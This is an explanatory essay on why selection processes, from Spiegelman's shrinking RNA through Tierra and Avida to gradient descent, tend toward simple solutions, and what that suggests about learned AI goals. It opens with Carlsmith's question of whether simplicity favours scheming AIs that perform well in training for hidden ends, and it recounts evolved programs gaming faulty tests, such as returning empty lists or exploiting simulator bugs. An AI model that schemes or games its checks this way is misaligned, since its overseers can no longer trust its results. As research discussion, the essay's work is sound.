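# Why optimization under selection tends toward simplicity, and what that means for learned goals

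## What do simplicity, efficiency and selection mean here?

Selection is any process that increases the share or influence of some variants over others because of what they do. Natural selection is the familiar example, and training an AI system by reward is also selection in a slightly looser sense. Both often produce something simple. When RNA molecules compete only on how fast they multiply, they lose most of their length. Artificial neural networks tend to learn functions with short descriptions out of all those that fit their data, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias.

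Simple outcomes can be very different, though. A system under pressure to be efficient might end up with a degenerate strategy, a trivial way of scoring well that does little or none of the intended task. Or it might end up with a general goal, a single aim that guides its behaviour across many situations, so that it doesn't need a separate habit for each. Which of the two does pressure for efficiency produce?

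Arguments about what goals AI systems will learn rely heavily on simplicity. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considered whether simplicity favours schemers, which are AIs that perform well in training as a means to some further goal. Carlsmith complained that people discussing the topic are often vague about which kind of simplicity they mean and how training is supposed to select for it.

### The basic terms

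A replicator is a molecule or program that gets copied, with occasional errors that later copies inherit. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve computer programs, quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's conditions for evolution: replication, variation and differential fitness. Fitness measures how well a variant leaves copies. In a computer, the experimenter can set it by hand, using a fitness function to score each variant (for example, by how far a simulated robot walks before it falls) and giving high scorers more offspring. Or the experimenter can set no target and let programs compete for processor time and memory, in which case the programs that copy themselves fastest spread.

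The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an artificial neural network as layers of simple processing units, and a weight as the strength of one connection between two units. Weights are numbers, billions or more in a large network, and together they determine the network's output for each input. The parameter–function map assigns to each setting of the weights the function the network computes, and many settings can give the same function.

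Gradient descent is the usual way of finding good weights. It uses a loss function, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The training program uses calculus to find how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight were slightly larger, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The weights *x* change at the rate −α∇U(*x*), where U is the loss, ∇U its gradient and α the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent repeats this process on small random batches of examples.

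In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives a reward, a number that reflects only how well it did, and nobody gives it the right answers. Its policy is the rule that maps its current state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) sets out the standard formulation, in which the aim is to find a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. When the agent is a neural network, its weights encode the policy, and gradient methods can adjust them here too.

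### Four things called "simple"

Description length, the sense of simplicity with the most theory behind it, is the number of bits needed to specify something in a given language. Its ideal form is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the thing. This length depends on the programming language, but any general-purpose language can run programs written in any other through an interpreter of fixed length, so the lengths in two languages differ by at most the length of an interpreter. That difference hardly matters for a very long object, but it might matter a lot when comparing two goals that each take a sentence to state. Carlsmith is unsure when it can safely be ignored.

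A strategy can also be simple in that it takes little time or computation to run. The time or computation it needs is its speed cost, which is separate from the length of its description.

Simplicity can also mean small size, measured by the number of letters in an RNA molecule, the memory a program occupies, or the number of weights a network devotes to a task. Carlsmith calls the network version "parameter simplicity" and often prefers it, because it requires no arbitrary choice of programming language and because training has to divide a limited number of weights among tasks.

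Finally, people call an outcome simple when it takes up a large share of the possibilities, so that a random setting of the weights, or a random program, would probably produce it. In this sense, "simpler hypotheses are more probable" is true by definition, which is why Carlsmith labels the sense trivial. For example, if someone in a town of a thousand people is a murderer, "the murderer is a man" is more probable at the outset than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", and calling it simpler only restates that. Short descriptions and large shares do tend to go together, but that is a discovery about programs, supported by a bound from algorithmic information theory, rather than a definition.

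Something can easily be simple or efficient in one sense but not in another. Consider the task of finding a factor of any nine-digit number. A search program that tries 2, 3, 4 and so on until something divides evenly fits in a few lines, but on an unlucky number it makes more than 30,000 attempts. A lookup table of precomputed answers gives an answer almost at once, but it has 900 million entries. Although the table takes up a lot of memory, its Kolmogorov complexity is small, because the short search program could print the whole table, given enough time. Similarly, a network with a billion weights, all of them zero, is very large but can be described completely in half a sentence.

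### Two ways to get a simple result

Simple variants may prevail because they require less time or fewer resources. A shorter molecule takes less time to copy, so it leaves more copies, and selection acts directly on its length. Simple variants may also prevail because there are more of them, so a blind search finds one before it finds anything elaborate. In that case, they would prevail even if larger variants required no extra time or resources.

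Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a model as a blend of fixed policies, each with a share *w* of the model's behaviour and an expected reward *r*. Each share depends on an adjustable score, and gradient ascent on reward changes a policy's score at the rate *w*(*r* − R), where R is the average reward of the blend. They prove that the share of every policy with less than the top reward shrinks to zero. So if size or running time lowers reward, policies that are larger or slower but otherwise no better disappear. A less expected result is that when two policies tie for the top reward, the one that starts with the larger share keeps pulling further ahead. The gap between their scores grows at the rate (*w*₁ − *w*₂)(*r* − R), which is positive as long as the first policy has the larger share and some worse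 policy still lowers the average. If simple policies happen to be common before training starts, they pull further ahead of equally rewarded policies, even if the reward doesn't penalize complexity.

The strength of this second effect depends on the learning rule. Evolutionary theorists often use the replicator equation, in which a variant's share grows in proportion to its fitness minus the average. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) lists that equation as the limit of certain reinforcement learning updates when the steps become very small. Under it, two equally fit variants keep the ratio they began with, so a head start lasts but does not grow.

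### Three programs that return sorted lists

Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts lists of numbers. The programmer sets up a process that tests candidate programs on 1,000 lists of 100 random numbers each and rewards them for returning the lists in order. Three candidates might get the reward.

| Program | Length | Work on a list of 100 | On a test list | On a new list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
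| Return an empty list | One line | One step | In order, since nothing is out of order | Still empty |
| Store the answers | About 100,000 numbers for the answers alone | Roughly 100 steps, to read the list and find its entry | Correct | No entry, so no answer |
| Sort | A few lines | From about 700 comparisons to about 5,000, depending on the method | Correct | Correct |

The program that returns an empty list is both the shortest and the fastest. It is also general in one sense, since it would earn full reward on any input list, but it is never useful. Only the sorter is general in the sense the programmer cares about.

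Suppose the programmer repairs the test so that the output must contain the same numbers as the input. Returning an empty list no longer works, and whether the table or the sorter wins depends on whether selection favors short programs or fast ones, and on task diversity, meaning how many different demands the selection process makes. With three test lists of two numbers each, the table may well be shorter than any sorting method. With a thousand long lists it is far longer, and because the lists are random, compression can't close the gap. Rewarding speed favors the table again, but if every trial uses new lists, the table fails because it has no stored answers for them. Even among sorters, shortness and speed can conflict. A program that tries every ordering until it finds the right one is very short but can be very slow, since a list of ten different numbers has 3,628,800 orderings.

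The empty-list example is partly real. Lehman and colleagues describe an evaluation at MIT Lincoln Lab in which GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, was given a sorting program with a bug. The tests measured whether the output was in order, and GenProg passed them by making the program return an empty list every time. In another project, the fitness function capped processor use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used hardly any processor time. Better fitness functions, or bans on certain behaviours, eventually led to proper repairs.

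In the sorting case, GenProg scored programs by the number of tests they passed, with no bonus for brevity or speed, so efficiency is a poor explanation for the result. More probably, many small edits would make the program return nothing and very few would fix it, so the search reached one of the useless edits first.

### A simple goal in a complicated system

The goal of a system that plans can be much simpler than the system itself. "Checkmate the opponent" is only three words, but a program that can do it against a strong player is far longer. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger uses a toy formula in which a system's complexity is roughly the sum of the complexities of its world model, its procedure for choosing actions, and its goal.

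Even the goal's own term in that sum may be smaller than it looks. A capable model already has concepts of many things because it needs them to predict and act, so its goal can be a pointer to one of them. Carlsmith compares "pleasure" with "wabi-sabi", the Japanese aesthetic of the imperfect and impermanent. Wabi-sabi is plausibly the harder concept to learn, but once a model has both, it isn't clear why pursuing wabi-sabi should take many more weights. A 20-bit label is enough to pick out any one of a million concepts. Carlsmith doubts that we should rely much on the pointer picture, and networks may not store goals separately at all. Still, the picture is enough to show that a goal's being simple to state doesn't imply that the whole system is simpler.

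A single broad goal may be shorter to describe than a set of habits but slower to act on. For example, an agent that aims to "end the decade as rich as possible" has to work out what to do each time it acts, whereas a habit triggers an action directly.

### How far gradient descent resembles natural selection

Much of the evidence about selection and simplicity comes from evolving molecules and programs, and its bearing on neural networks depends on how closely training resembles evolution. The two are more alike mathematically than they look. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) randomly mutated all the weights of a single network and kept or rejected each mutation with a probability that depended on the change in loss. In the limit of small mutations, the weights follow gradient descent when averaged over many runs. In *Direct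 From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) showed that stochastic gradient descent faithfully simulates an evolving asexual population once one adds the right random noise to represent genetic drift. Grimmer's derivation leaves out sexual reproduction, and Whitelam and colleagues note that more complicated schemes, such as those that mutate a network's wiring, do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

The differences matter more for simplicity. Gradient descent adjusts one model, whereas natural selection acts on a population. Companies do create a population of sorts when they release successive models and the market drops the weak ones, but *The Selfish Machine*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this is a marginal case of natural selection that meets only the minimum requirements, not a paradigmatic one. The policies inside a single model can also serve as a population. Barzdukas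 and colleagues trained a small language model to answer about half the time as "Alice", who answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and half the time as "Bob", who does the reverse. After reinforcement learning on A questions alone, the model always answered as Alice, and its accuracy on the B questions, which were the same questions under another label, fell from 40% to zero.

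Gradient descent also computes which way to move every weight at every step, while evolution relies on random mutations that selection then keeps or discards. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues from this that natural selection favours simple solutions much more strongly than gradient descent does. Natural selection had to encode everything it built into a human in a genome of about 750 megabytes, at a handful of bits per generation, while gradient descent can write huge numbers of separate patterns directly into the weights. Yudkowsky and Soares infer the difference from these capacities rather than measuring it, and they grant that gradient descent keeps some bias toward simplicity.

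A replicator uses resources to copy every letter of its sequence each time it reproduces, but gradient descent doesn't have to copy a network's weights. Developers usually fix the number of weights before training begins, and an idle weight doesn't reduce reward unless they add a penalty for it. So the most direct link between efficiency and smallness is mostly missing. Efficiency can still favor simplicity indirectly, because a strategy that needs fewer weights leaves more of them free for other work that raises reward. Carlsmith finds this the most convincing reason to expect training to select for simplicity at all.

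## Why do replicators shrink when copying is all that counts?

RNA is a chain of four kinds of nucleotide. An enzyme that copies RNA adds one nucleotide at a time, so longer strands take longer to copy. In the 1960s Sol Spiegelman, a molecular biologist at the University of Illinois, set up an experiment in which that delay mattered more than almost anything else. He used the RNA of Qβ, a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli* and carries all its genes on a single RNA strand. An enzyme called a replicase attaches to this strand and assembles a new one from loose nucleotides. In nature, an infected cell makes the key part of the replicase from one of the virus's genes. Spiegelman's group had learned to purify the replicase, so they could mix it with nucleotides and RNA in a test tube and let the RNA multiply without a cell.

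### Seventy-four transfers

Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, asked what would happen to Qβ RNA if the only demand on it were to obey "the Biblical injunction, multiply" as fast as possible. They added a little of the RNA to a quarter of a millilitre of solution containing replicase and nucleotides, and kept the mixture at 35°C for 20 minutes. Then they moved 8% of it into a tube with fresh replicase and nucleotides but no other RNA. They made 74 such transfers.

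They also cut the time between transfers in steps, from 20 minutes to 15, 10, 7 and finally 5. As the RNA began copying faster, a 20-minute wait would have given slower molecules time to finish copies too. With shorter waits, the droplet mostly carried over whatever had finished first.

After just four transfers, the tubes stopped producing RNA that could infect bacteria. By the ninth, the group could find no RNA of the original size. The RNA kept shrinking in steps, and by the end it had lost 83% of its length and was producing new copies 15 times as fast as the full viral RNA.

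Copying RNA in a test tube doesn't by itself ruin it. According to the National Library of Medicine's *RNA Replicase and Spiegelman's "Little Monster," 1961-1969*, Spiegelman took Qβ RNA through fifteen transfers in 1965, and the resulting RNA could still produce virus as well as natural RNA could. But in the 1967 experiment, his group chose the intervals between transfers to select the molecules that were completed first.

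### How short did it get?

Sources disagree about the lengths, partly because nobody could sequence the whole molecule at the time. Mills and colleagues estimated the final molecule's weight at about 170,000 daltons from how quickly it moved through a gel, which corresponds to roughly 500 nucleotides. Levisohn and Spiegelman (1969), in *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules*, put it at 550 nucleotides out of an original 3,600. The National Library of Medicine gives 470 out of 3,300. *The Three Faces of Riboviral Spontaneous Mutation* gives the modern figure for the full genome, 4,217 nucleotides. If 550 is about right for the final molecule, it lost about 87% of its original length.

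The RNA that ended Spiegelman's 1967 series is often confused with MDV-1, a different, 218-nucleotide molecule that his group described and named in 1972. Popular accounts of "Spiegelman's Monster" usually give its final length as 218 nucleotides, and the mistake has reached the scholarly literature. *Viruses and Evolution*, a 2019 review, describes a reduction from 4,217 nucleotides to 218 in 74 generations. *Nucleotide sequence of microvariant RNA* (1975) gives MDV-1's length as 220 and calls it an endogenous product of the replicase, meaning that it appears in the reaction without anyone adding it. Part of its sequence matches Qβ RNA, and *An in vivo recombinant RNA capable of autocatalytic synthesis by Qβ replicase* (1988) raises the possibility that it began as a by-product of the virus's replication.

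"Seventy-four generations" is also wrong, because 74 is the number of transfers. Each transfer carried over only 8% of the mixture, so the RNA had to multiply 12.5-fold in each tube just to maintain its numbers. That takes between three and four doublings per tube, or about 270 over the whole experiment.

### The arithmetic of being short

Suppose copying time is proportional to length and there is plenty of enzyme. In the time a molecule of 3,000 letters doubles once, a molecule of 500 letters doubles six times. The long molecule becomes 2 and the short one becomes 64, so the ratio of short to long grows by a factor of 32. A transfer takes the same fraction of both types, so the new tube starts with the same ratio. If the short type starts as one molecule in a million, it matches the long type in number after four such rounds, since 32 × 32 × 32 × 32 is a little over a million. After a fifth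 round it outnumbers the long type by about 32 to 1.

Small deletions spread much more slowly than large ones. A molecule of 2,700 letters gains about 8% on its 3,000-letter parent each time the parent doubles, so it would need around 180 of those doublings to go from one in a million to as common as the parent. A single large deletion will therefore usually overtake a series of small ones, if the molecule can still be copied. That would explain why the RNA shrank in steps.

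In a real tube, the amount of RNA grows linearly instead of doubling once there are more RNA molecules than enzyme molecules, and the advantage of being short is probably smaller than the calculation suggests.

Shorter length explains only part of the 15-fold speed-up. The final molecule was about a sixth as long as the original, so if the replicase had kept joining nucleotides at the same overall rate, it would have made about six times as many copies. The overall rate also rose by a factor of 2.6, and multiplying the two gives about 15. Mills and colleagues suggested that the RNA had come to work better with the replicase as well as becoming smaller.

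### What stops the shrinking

Qβ replicase has to recognise an RNA strand before it can copy it, so a molecule that loses the recognition sites leaves no copies, however short it is. Mills and colleagues pointed out that their shortened RNA was therefore quite different from a random fragment of the virus, since random fragments can't complete the copying process. The review *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* reports that the final RNA had lost all three of the virus's genes but kept the recognition sequence.

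The 1967 molecule was still not the shortest that the enzyme can copy. *Nucleotide sequence of microvariant RNA* describes a replicating molecule of only 114 nucleotides. Perhaps more transfers would have shortened the 1967 molecule further, or perhaps some of its remaining nucleotides helped it fold into a shape that the enzyme copied well.

Levisohn and Spiegelman's later experiments give some support to the second idea. They ran the transfers with only 1% or 2% of the usual amount of one nucleotide, C. In this depleted mixture, the best variant doubled every 1.16 minutes, against 1.81 minutes for a variant selected under normal conditions. It achieved this without getting noticeably shorter or using fewer Cs, since both variants contained 24.8% C. The new variant also did better when any one of the other three nucleotides was scarce. Levisohn and Spiegelman thought its folded shape might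 be changing how the enzyme worked. They also selected a variant that resisted a chemical inhibitor, and they saw very little change in length in any of the variants they had selected so far. So even for a bare molecule in a tube, shrinking is only one way to copy faster, and it seems to have reached its limit early.

### Errors put a second limit on length

Longer molecules are also harder to copy correctly. If the enzyme gets each letter wrong with probability *u*, the chance of a perfect copy of an *L*-letter molecule is (1 − *u*)^*L*. With one error per thousand letters, 61% of copies of a 500-letter molecule are perfect, but only 5% of copies of a 3,000-letter one.

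The German chemist Manfred Eigen worked out in 1971 what this means for a population. Take the fastest-copying sequence, and suppose that it copies σ times as fast as its mutants do on average. Only a fraction (1 − *u*)^*L* of its copies are the same as itself, and the rest swell the ranks of the mutants. If mutations back to the original are too rare to matter, the sequence can hold its place only if

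σ(1 − *u*)^*L* > 1, which for small *u* means roughly *L* < ln σ / *u*.

This limit is the error threshold. Beyond it, even the fastest-copying sequence disappears from the population, because it produces mutants more quickly than it replaces itself. With one error per thousand letters and a tenfold advantage, the longest sequence that selection can maintain is about 2,300 letters. Raising the advantage to a hundredfold only doubles that, to about 4,600, because the maximum length is proportional to the logarithm of the advantage. Halving the error rate has the same effect, so accurate copying is the more promising route to a long genome.

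Errors and copying time penalise different letters, though. A useless stretch of RNA takes time to copy, but a mistake in it does no harm, so *L* in Eigen's formula counts only the letters that matter. Competition for speed removes useless stretches, whereas too many errors can destroy the letters a molecule needs. The viral genes did nothing in Spiegelman's tubes, so copying time explains their loss better than errors do.

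### Tierra

Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, built a digital counterpart of these experiments called Tierra. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes it in detail. The replicators are small programs in the memory of a simulated computer, which has room for about 60,000 instructions. Ray wrote the first program, an 80-instruction "ancestor," by hand. It finds its own beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves a block of memory that size, and copies itself into the block one instruction at a time. The simulated computer gives each program a turn on the processor, flips bits at random to create mutations, and starts deleting programs when the memory is 80% full, mainly old ones and ones that make errors. It does not score the programs or set them a target.

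Bit flips change instructions without adding or removing any, so a program's descendants get shorter only when a mutation disrupts the way it measures or copies itself. One flip turns the marker for the ancestor's copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The mutant then calculates its length as 45 and copies only its first 45 instructions, so its offspring have no copying routine. But Tierra only prevents programs from writing over each other's memory and lets them run each other's code. When a 45-instruction program searches for a copying routine, it can find and run a neighbour's. Ray called such programs parasites, and *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* describes RNAs that similarly depend on replicase encoded by other RNAs.

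Programs that copy themselves also shrank. Ray reported in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that the smallest had 22 instructions and needed 146 processor steps to copy itself, while the ancestor needed 839 for its first copy. The smaller program was nearly six times as fast, though it was more than a quarter of the ancestor's length. As with the RNA, part of the gain came from more efficient copying, since the 22-instruction program takes six steps to copy each instruction and the ancestor takes ten.

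Even strong selection for small size can fail to find the smallest program. In other runs, the programs stopped shrinking at 27 or 30 instructions, however long Ray left them running. A 22-instruction solution existed, but Ray concluded that these populations were stuck at local optima, from which evolution couldn't easily reach it.

The shortest program isn't necessarily the most efficient at copying, either. After a very long run, Ray examined a 36-instruction program and found that it copied three instructions on each pass through its copying loop instead of one. Programmers call this unrolling the loop. It takes more code, but the program doesn't have to check as often whether it has finished. The program took six steps to copy each instruction, the same as the 22-instruction one, and would have taken five without the extra code it ran to double its share of processor time.

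### Changing the price of length

In Tierra, Ray could change how a program's length affected its copying speed and leave everything else alone. He could make the number of steps a program gets in each turn proportional to its length raised to some power *p*. Copying a program of length *L* takes a number of steps roughly proportional to *L*, so the number of turns it needs is roughly proportional to *L*/*L*^*p*, or *L*^(1 − *p*). If every program gets the same number of steps (*p* = 0), a program that is twice as long needs twice as many turns. If steps are proportional to length (*p* = 1), the extra steps offset the extra copying, and both programs need the same number of turns. If *p* is 2, the longer program needs only half as many turns.

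| Power *p* | Selection favours | What happened in Ray's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Small programs | Parasites multiplied. At the best mutation rate, sizes fell to between 22 and 30 instructions within about 300 million executed instructions |
| Exactly 1 | Neither | Sizes stayed in the eighties for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions, then jumped to between 400 and 800 |
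| Above 1 | Large programs | Sizes usually rose steadily to the upper hundreds. One run passed 23,000 |

The neutral runs are the clearest evidence that programs in Tierra shrink because longer ones take longer to copy. The other possible cause is that short programs are easier for a blind search to find. If that were enough, programs should have shrunk in the neutral runs too. They didn't, although Ray did only a few runs that long.

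The neutral runs also produced what looks like a case of Eigen's threshold. In two of them, the average program grew about tenfold while the mutation rate stayed the same. The whole population died soon after the most common programs reached between 700 and 1,400 instructions. Ray usually set the copying error rate at one flipped bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions. At those rates, a copy of the 80-instruction ancestor is perfect more than 90% of the time, but a copy of a 1,000-instruction program is perfect only 37% to 67% of the time. Ray guessed that few programs could still copy themselves exactly and that the genomes had "melted".

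But evolution can't shorten replicators without mutations. In Ray's experiments with selection for small size, programs shrank fastest when mutations affected one in four of them per generation, and more slowly at each lower rate. When mutations affected half or more, the population often died out.

### When a small winner is a cheat

Evolution sometimes produces something tiny because the test is faulty. In an anecdote collected by Lehman and colleagues, Nick Cheney's group evolved soft robots, made of cells, to move across simulated ground. To save computing time, the simulator used coarser time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots shrank to just a few cells. With such coarse steps, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed them back out, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly. The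 group had to raise the minimum body size and change how the simulator handled time steps and ground contact.

Another case in the collection involved neural networks meant to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune changed the edible objects at random in every generation, so that networks couldn't inherit the answers. Yet some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their input, including what the objects looked like. The experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network could get everything right by doing the opposite of whatever had just worked. This stopped working once the researchers randomised the order.

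Like Spiegelman's RNA, those robots and networks had shed nearly everything, but they got high scores without doing what the researchers wanted. Once the researchers fixed the measure, the tiny solutions lost their advantage. Spiegelman's measure needed no fixing, because he wanted RNA that multiplied quickly and the short RNA did. If he had wanted infectious virus and used copying speed as a stand-in for it, the same molecule would have scored well without being infectious.

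Cheating doesn't require being small, either. When Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for their average speed over the ground during a ten-second life, they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. Falling was easier to evolve than walking, but it didn't make the creatures any smaller. Sims prevented this by letting the creatures settle before he started measuring their speed.

### What gets thrown away

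Qβ RNA and Tierra's parasites both lost functions that their environment supplied or didn't test. One of the three genes the RNA lost encodes the virus's part of the replicase, and the experimenters were supplying replicase. The other two encode proteins that form the virus's coat and get it into and out of a bacterium, and nothing in the tubes tested whether the RNA could do either. Tierra's parasites lost their copying routine because their neighbours provided one. They kept the code that measures their length and allocates memory, which their neighbours didn't do for them.

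These shorter replicators are efficient only in the environment that produced them. A 45-instruction parasite can't copy itself alone. Ray found that in mixed populations, parasites died off whenever their hosts became scarce, which let the hosts recover and the cycle begin again. The short RNA never faced such a shortage, because Mills and colleagues put fresh enzyme in every tube.

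## When does selection favour longer, more capable programs?

Spiegelman's RNA and Ray's small programs evolved in environments that rewarded only copying, so code for any other purpose was a disadvantage. Avida, a system of self-copying programs that builds on Tierra, makes it easy to test whether selection adds code when the environment rewards something else. Each program has private memory, so it can't run its neighbours' code as Tierra's parasites did. A program can get extra processor time by computing logic functions of binary numbers it takes from its environment.

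### One ancestor, three worlds

Ofria, Adami and Collier (2003), in *Selective Pressures on Genomes in Molecular Evolution*, started each population from a single program of 20 instructions that could copy itself. Each population grew to 3,600 programs and ran for 50,000 updates, each long enough for the average program to execute 30 instructions. Mutations changed 0.75% of copied instructions. In the simplest world, programs received no reward for computation. In the second, they received extra processor time for performing any of 10 logic operations, and in the third, any of 78. The researchers ran 100 populations in each world.

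When programs received extra processor time for performing computations, they evolved code to perform those computations, and the more operations a world rewarded, the longer the average genome became. The longer programs took more time to copy themselves, but the extra processor time more than made up for it. Without rewards, the programs developed no genes beyond those for replication.

The researchers had also removed most of the usual penalty for length by scaling each program's processor time to its length, much as Ray did in his neutral runs. In separate runs, they kept the penalty and moved programs that had evolved in a complex world to one that rewarded only copying. Those genomes shrank as they lost code that no longer brought rewards. Selection therefore favoured computing code only where it was rewarded, but the growing programs never faced the full penalty for their length.

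### What a new function has to earn

A rough calculation suggests that the programs could have gained enough processor time to make up for being longer. If copying time is proportional to length, a program that grows from 20 instructions to 30 copies itself only two-thirds as often, so the new code has to raise its processor time by at least half to offset the slowdown. Rewards in Avida are often far larger. In the setup that *Evolution of genome size in asexual populations* (2015) describes, the easiest functions double a program's processor time and the hardest multiplies it by 32.

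The hardest function is EQU, which compares two binary numbers and marks the positions where they match. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) reports that the shortest program that can compute it has nearly 20 instructions. Adding 20 instructions to a 20-instruction program would halve its copying rate, but with 32 times the processor time it would still copy itself 16 times as fast as before.

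Copying errors are a second disadvantage of longer programs. Ofria and colleagues measure a program's real rate of growth as its copying rate multiplied by the chance that a copy still works as well as the original. Suppose a function doubles a program's processor time and needs ten extra instructions, none of which can tolerate a mistake, and that the added length has no other disadvantage. If errors affect 0.25% of instructions, all ten are copied correctly 97.5% of the time, and the function multiplies growth by 1.95. If errors affect 10% of instructions, all ten are copied correctly only 35% of the time, and the function multiplies growth by 0.70, so selection works against it.

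Gupta, LaBar and colleagues (2016, *Evolution of Genome Size in Asexual Digital Organisms*) ran 100 Avida populations for 200,000 generations at each of six mutation rates between those two extremes. The higher the mutation rate, the smaller the genomes and the fewer functions they computed. In other populations, they changed the rate halfway through. Long genomes began to shrink when the rate rose, and short genomes began to grow when it fell.

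Genomes usually grew before they gained a function. An insertion in these runs duplicated a stretch of the program, and later mutations could turn the spare copy into something new. At the lowest mutation rate, 87% of new functions had an insertion within the previous 20 ancestors. But 60% had a deletion in the same window, so some of those insertions were probably coincidental. Still, insertions at this mutation rate usually raised fitness and deletions usually lowered it, which suggests that the extra length was often useful from the start.

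### Growth that nobody paid for

Programs can also grow when the extra code is slightly harmful. LaBar and Adami (2016), in *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, started Avida populations of different sizes from a 15-instruction ancestor and ran them for 250,000 generations. Median program length reached 36 instructions in populations of 10,000 and 35 in populations of ten, but stayed lower in populations of intermediate size. In the large populations, programs grew through rare beneficial insertions. In the small ones, many of the insertions that spread were slightly harmful, because chance matters more than a small disadvantage when only ten programs are competing.

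Some of that harmful code later became useful. The surviving ten-program populations ended with a median of four functions, compared with one in the largest populations. But 47 of the 100 smallest populations died out after their genomes grew long and accumulated damage. When the researchers made deletions nine times as common as insertions, instead of equally common, small populations no longer evolved more functions than large ones.

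Growth without benefit is a more persistent problem in genetic programming, where a computer breeds programs for a task by scoring them and recombining pieces of the better ones, an operation called crossover. The programs often keep getting longer after their scores stop improving, which practitioners call bloat. The score usually depends only on a program's output, and the breeding system does the copying, so surplus code puts a program at almost no disadvantage. This explains why selection fails to remove the surplus code, but not why it builds up.

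One explanation is that useless code protects useful code. If each round of breeding changes one randomly chosen instruction in every program, a program made up of only 20 working instructions always has a working instruction changed. With 80 useless instructions added, this happens only one time in five, so the padded program has more offspring that work. Padding protects Avida programs much less, because their copying errors occur at a fixed rate per instruction. Twenty working instructions have the same number of errors on average, however much code surrounds them.

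A related explanation for program growth is that, among offspring that still work, crossover tends to add larger pieces than it removes. It can remove a piece without harm only if the piece lies entirely within useless code, which tends to limit the piece's size, but the replacement can be any size.

William Langdon and Riccardo Poli argued that bloat can occur without any protective effect, because there are more long programs than short ones. A program that returns *x* can also be written to return *x* + 0, or *x* + 0 + 0, and the number of ways to write the same function increases rapidly with length. Once a search stops finding better programs, it moves among equally good ones, most of which are longer. The code can therefore grow while the function it computes stays just as simple.

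Later work by Poli and others pointed to the small programs that crossover creates. Swapping branches between two programs leaves their average size unchanged, but repeated swapping produces many tiny programs. These are usually too short to do the task, so selection discards them and the average size goes up. All four mechanisms could operate in the same run.

The common remedies are to limit program size or to subtract points for each instruction. If the penalty is *c* points per instruction, a block of *n* instructions raises the net score only if it adds more than *cn* points. A small penalty removes padding, but a large one can outweigh the gain from even the first useful step, and the population then collapses into tiny programs that do almost none of the task.

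### Parasites make complexity pay

In the Avida experiments described so far, harder functions evolved because the experimenters rewarded them. Zaman and colleagues instead gave every function the same reward. A program needed only one function to obtain resources, so the rewards did not directly favour difficult functions. In half of the populations, the researchers added parasites, programs that could infect a host if the two shared at least one function. A successful parasite took 80% of the host's processor time.

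All the hosts started out computing NOT, the simplest function. EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without them. The researchers attribute this to a kind of memory in the parasite population. A host could escape infection by switching to a new function, but not by returning to an old one, because the parasites could still infect earlier kinds of hosts. The functions that hosts hadn't yet tried were mostly harder.

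Two further treatments support this explanation. When the researchers repeatedly reduced the hosts and parasites to single individuals, which wiped out the parasites' diversity, the hosts' functions ended up no more complex than in populations without parasites. When they replayed the changing mix of parasites from earlier runs, so that parasites varied but didn't respond to the current hosts, complexity rose, but less than it did with coevolving parasites.

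RNA shows a similar effect on length. Spiegelman's group supplied the replicase, but in *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution*, the RNA had to keep the gene for the viral part of the replicase. The researchers mixed a "host" RNA of about 2,040 nucleotides, which carried this gene, with the machinery that translates genes into proteins. They put the mixture in oil as droplets about two thousandths of a millimetre across. After each five-hour round, they replaced 80% of the droplets with fresh ones that contained no RNA, and stirred hard enough to make droplets merge and split.

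Within two rounds, parasitic RNAs of about 220 nucleotides appeared that had lost the gene for the copying enzyme. In a test tube with equal amounts of both, an early parasite multiplied about 200-fold in three hours, while the original host less than doubled. Droplets help the hosts survive because a parasite in a droplet without a host has no enzyme to copy it.

The hosts also evolved. By round 99, the most common host multiplied about 700-fold alongside the same parasite, which hardly multiplied. New parasites of about 1,070 and 510 nucleotides then appeared, and each could multiply alongside the host from the same period. They had kept part of a site that replicase recognises, which the shortest parasites had lost. The researchers propose that the hosts' replicase had become more selective about what it copied, so parasites needed a longer sequence to be copied. After 120 rounds, or 600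 hours, there were at least two lineages of hosts and three of parasites.

Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022), in *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, continued the experiment to 240 rounds, or 1,200 hours. Parasites of about 500 nucleotides dominated the second half, and the 220-nucleotide kind appeared only briefly and in small amounts. For roughly the last 50 rounds, three host lineages and two parasite lineages coexisted, and one host's replicase could copy all five. Two repeat runs started from RNA preserved around round 75 also produced several coexisting lineages, with different mutations.

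A parasite more than twice as long as its rival prevailed, even though the shorter one was still faster to copy. The hosts became more varied and kept a long gene whose product their environment no longer supplied, but they stayed at about 2,000 nucleotides.

### More function in the same 32 bytes

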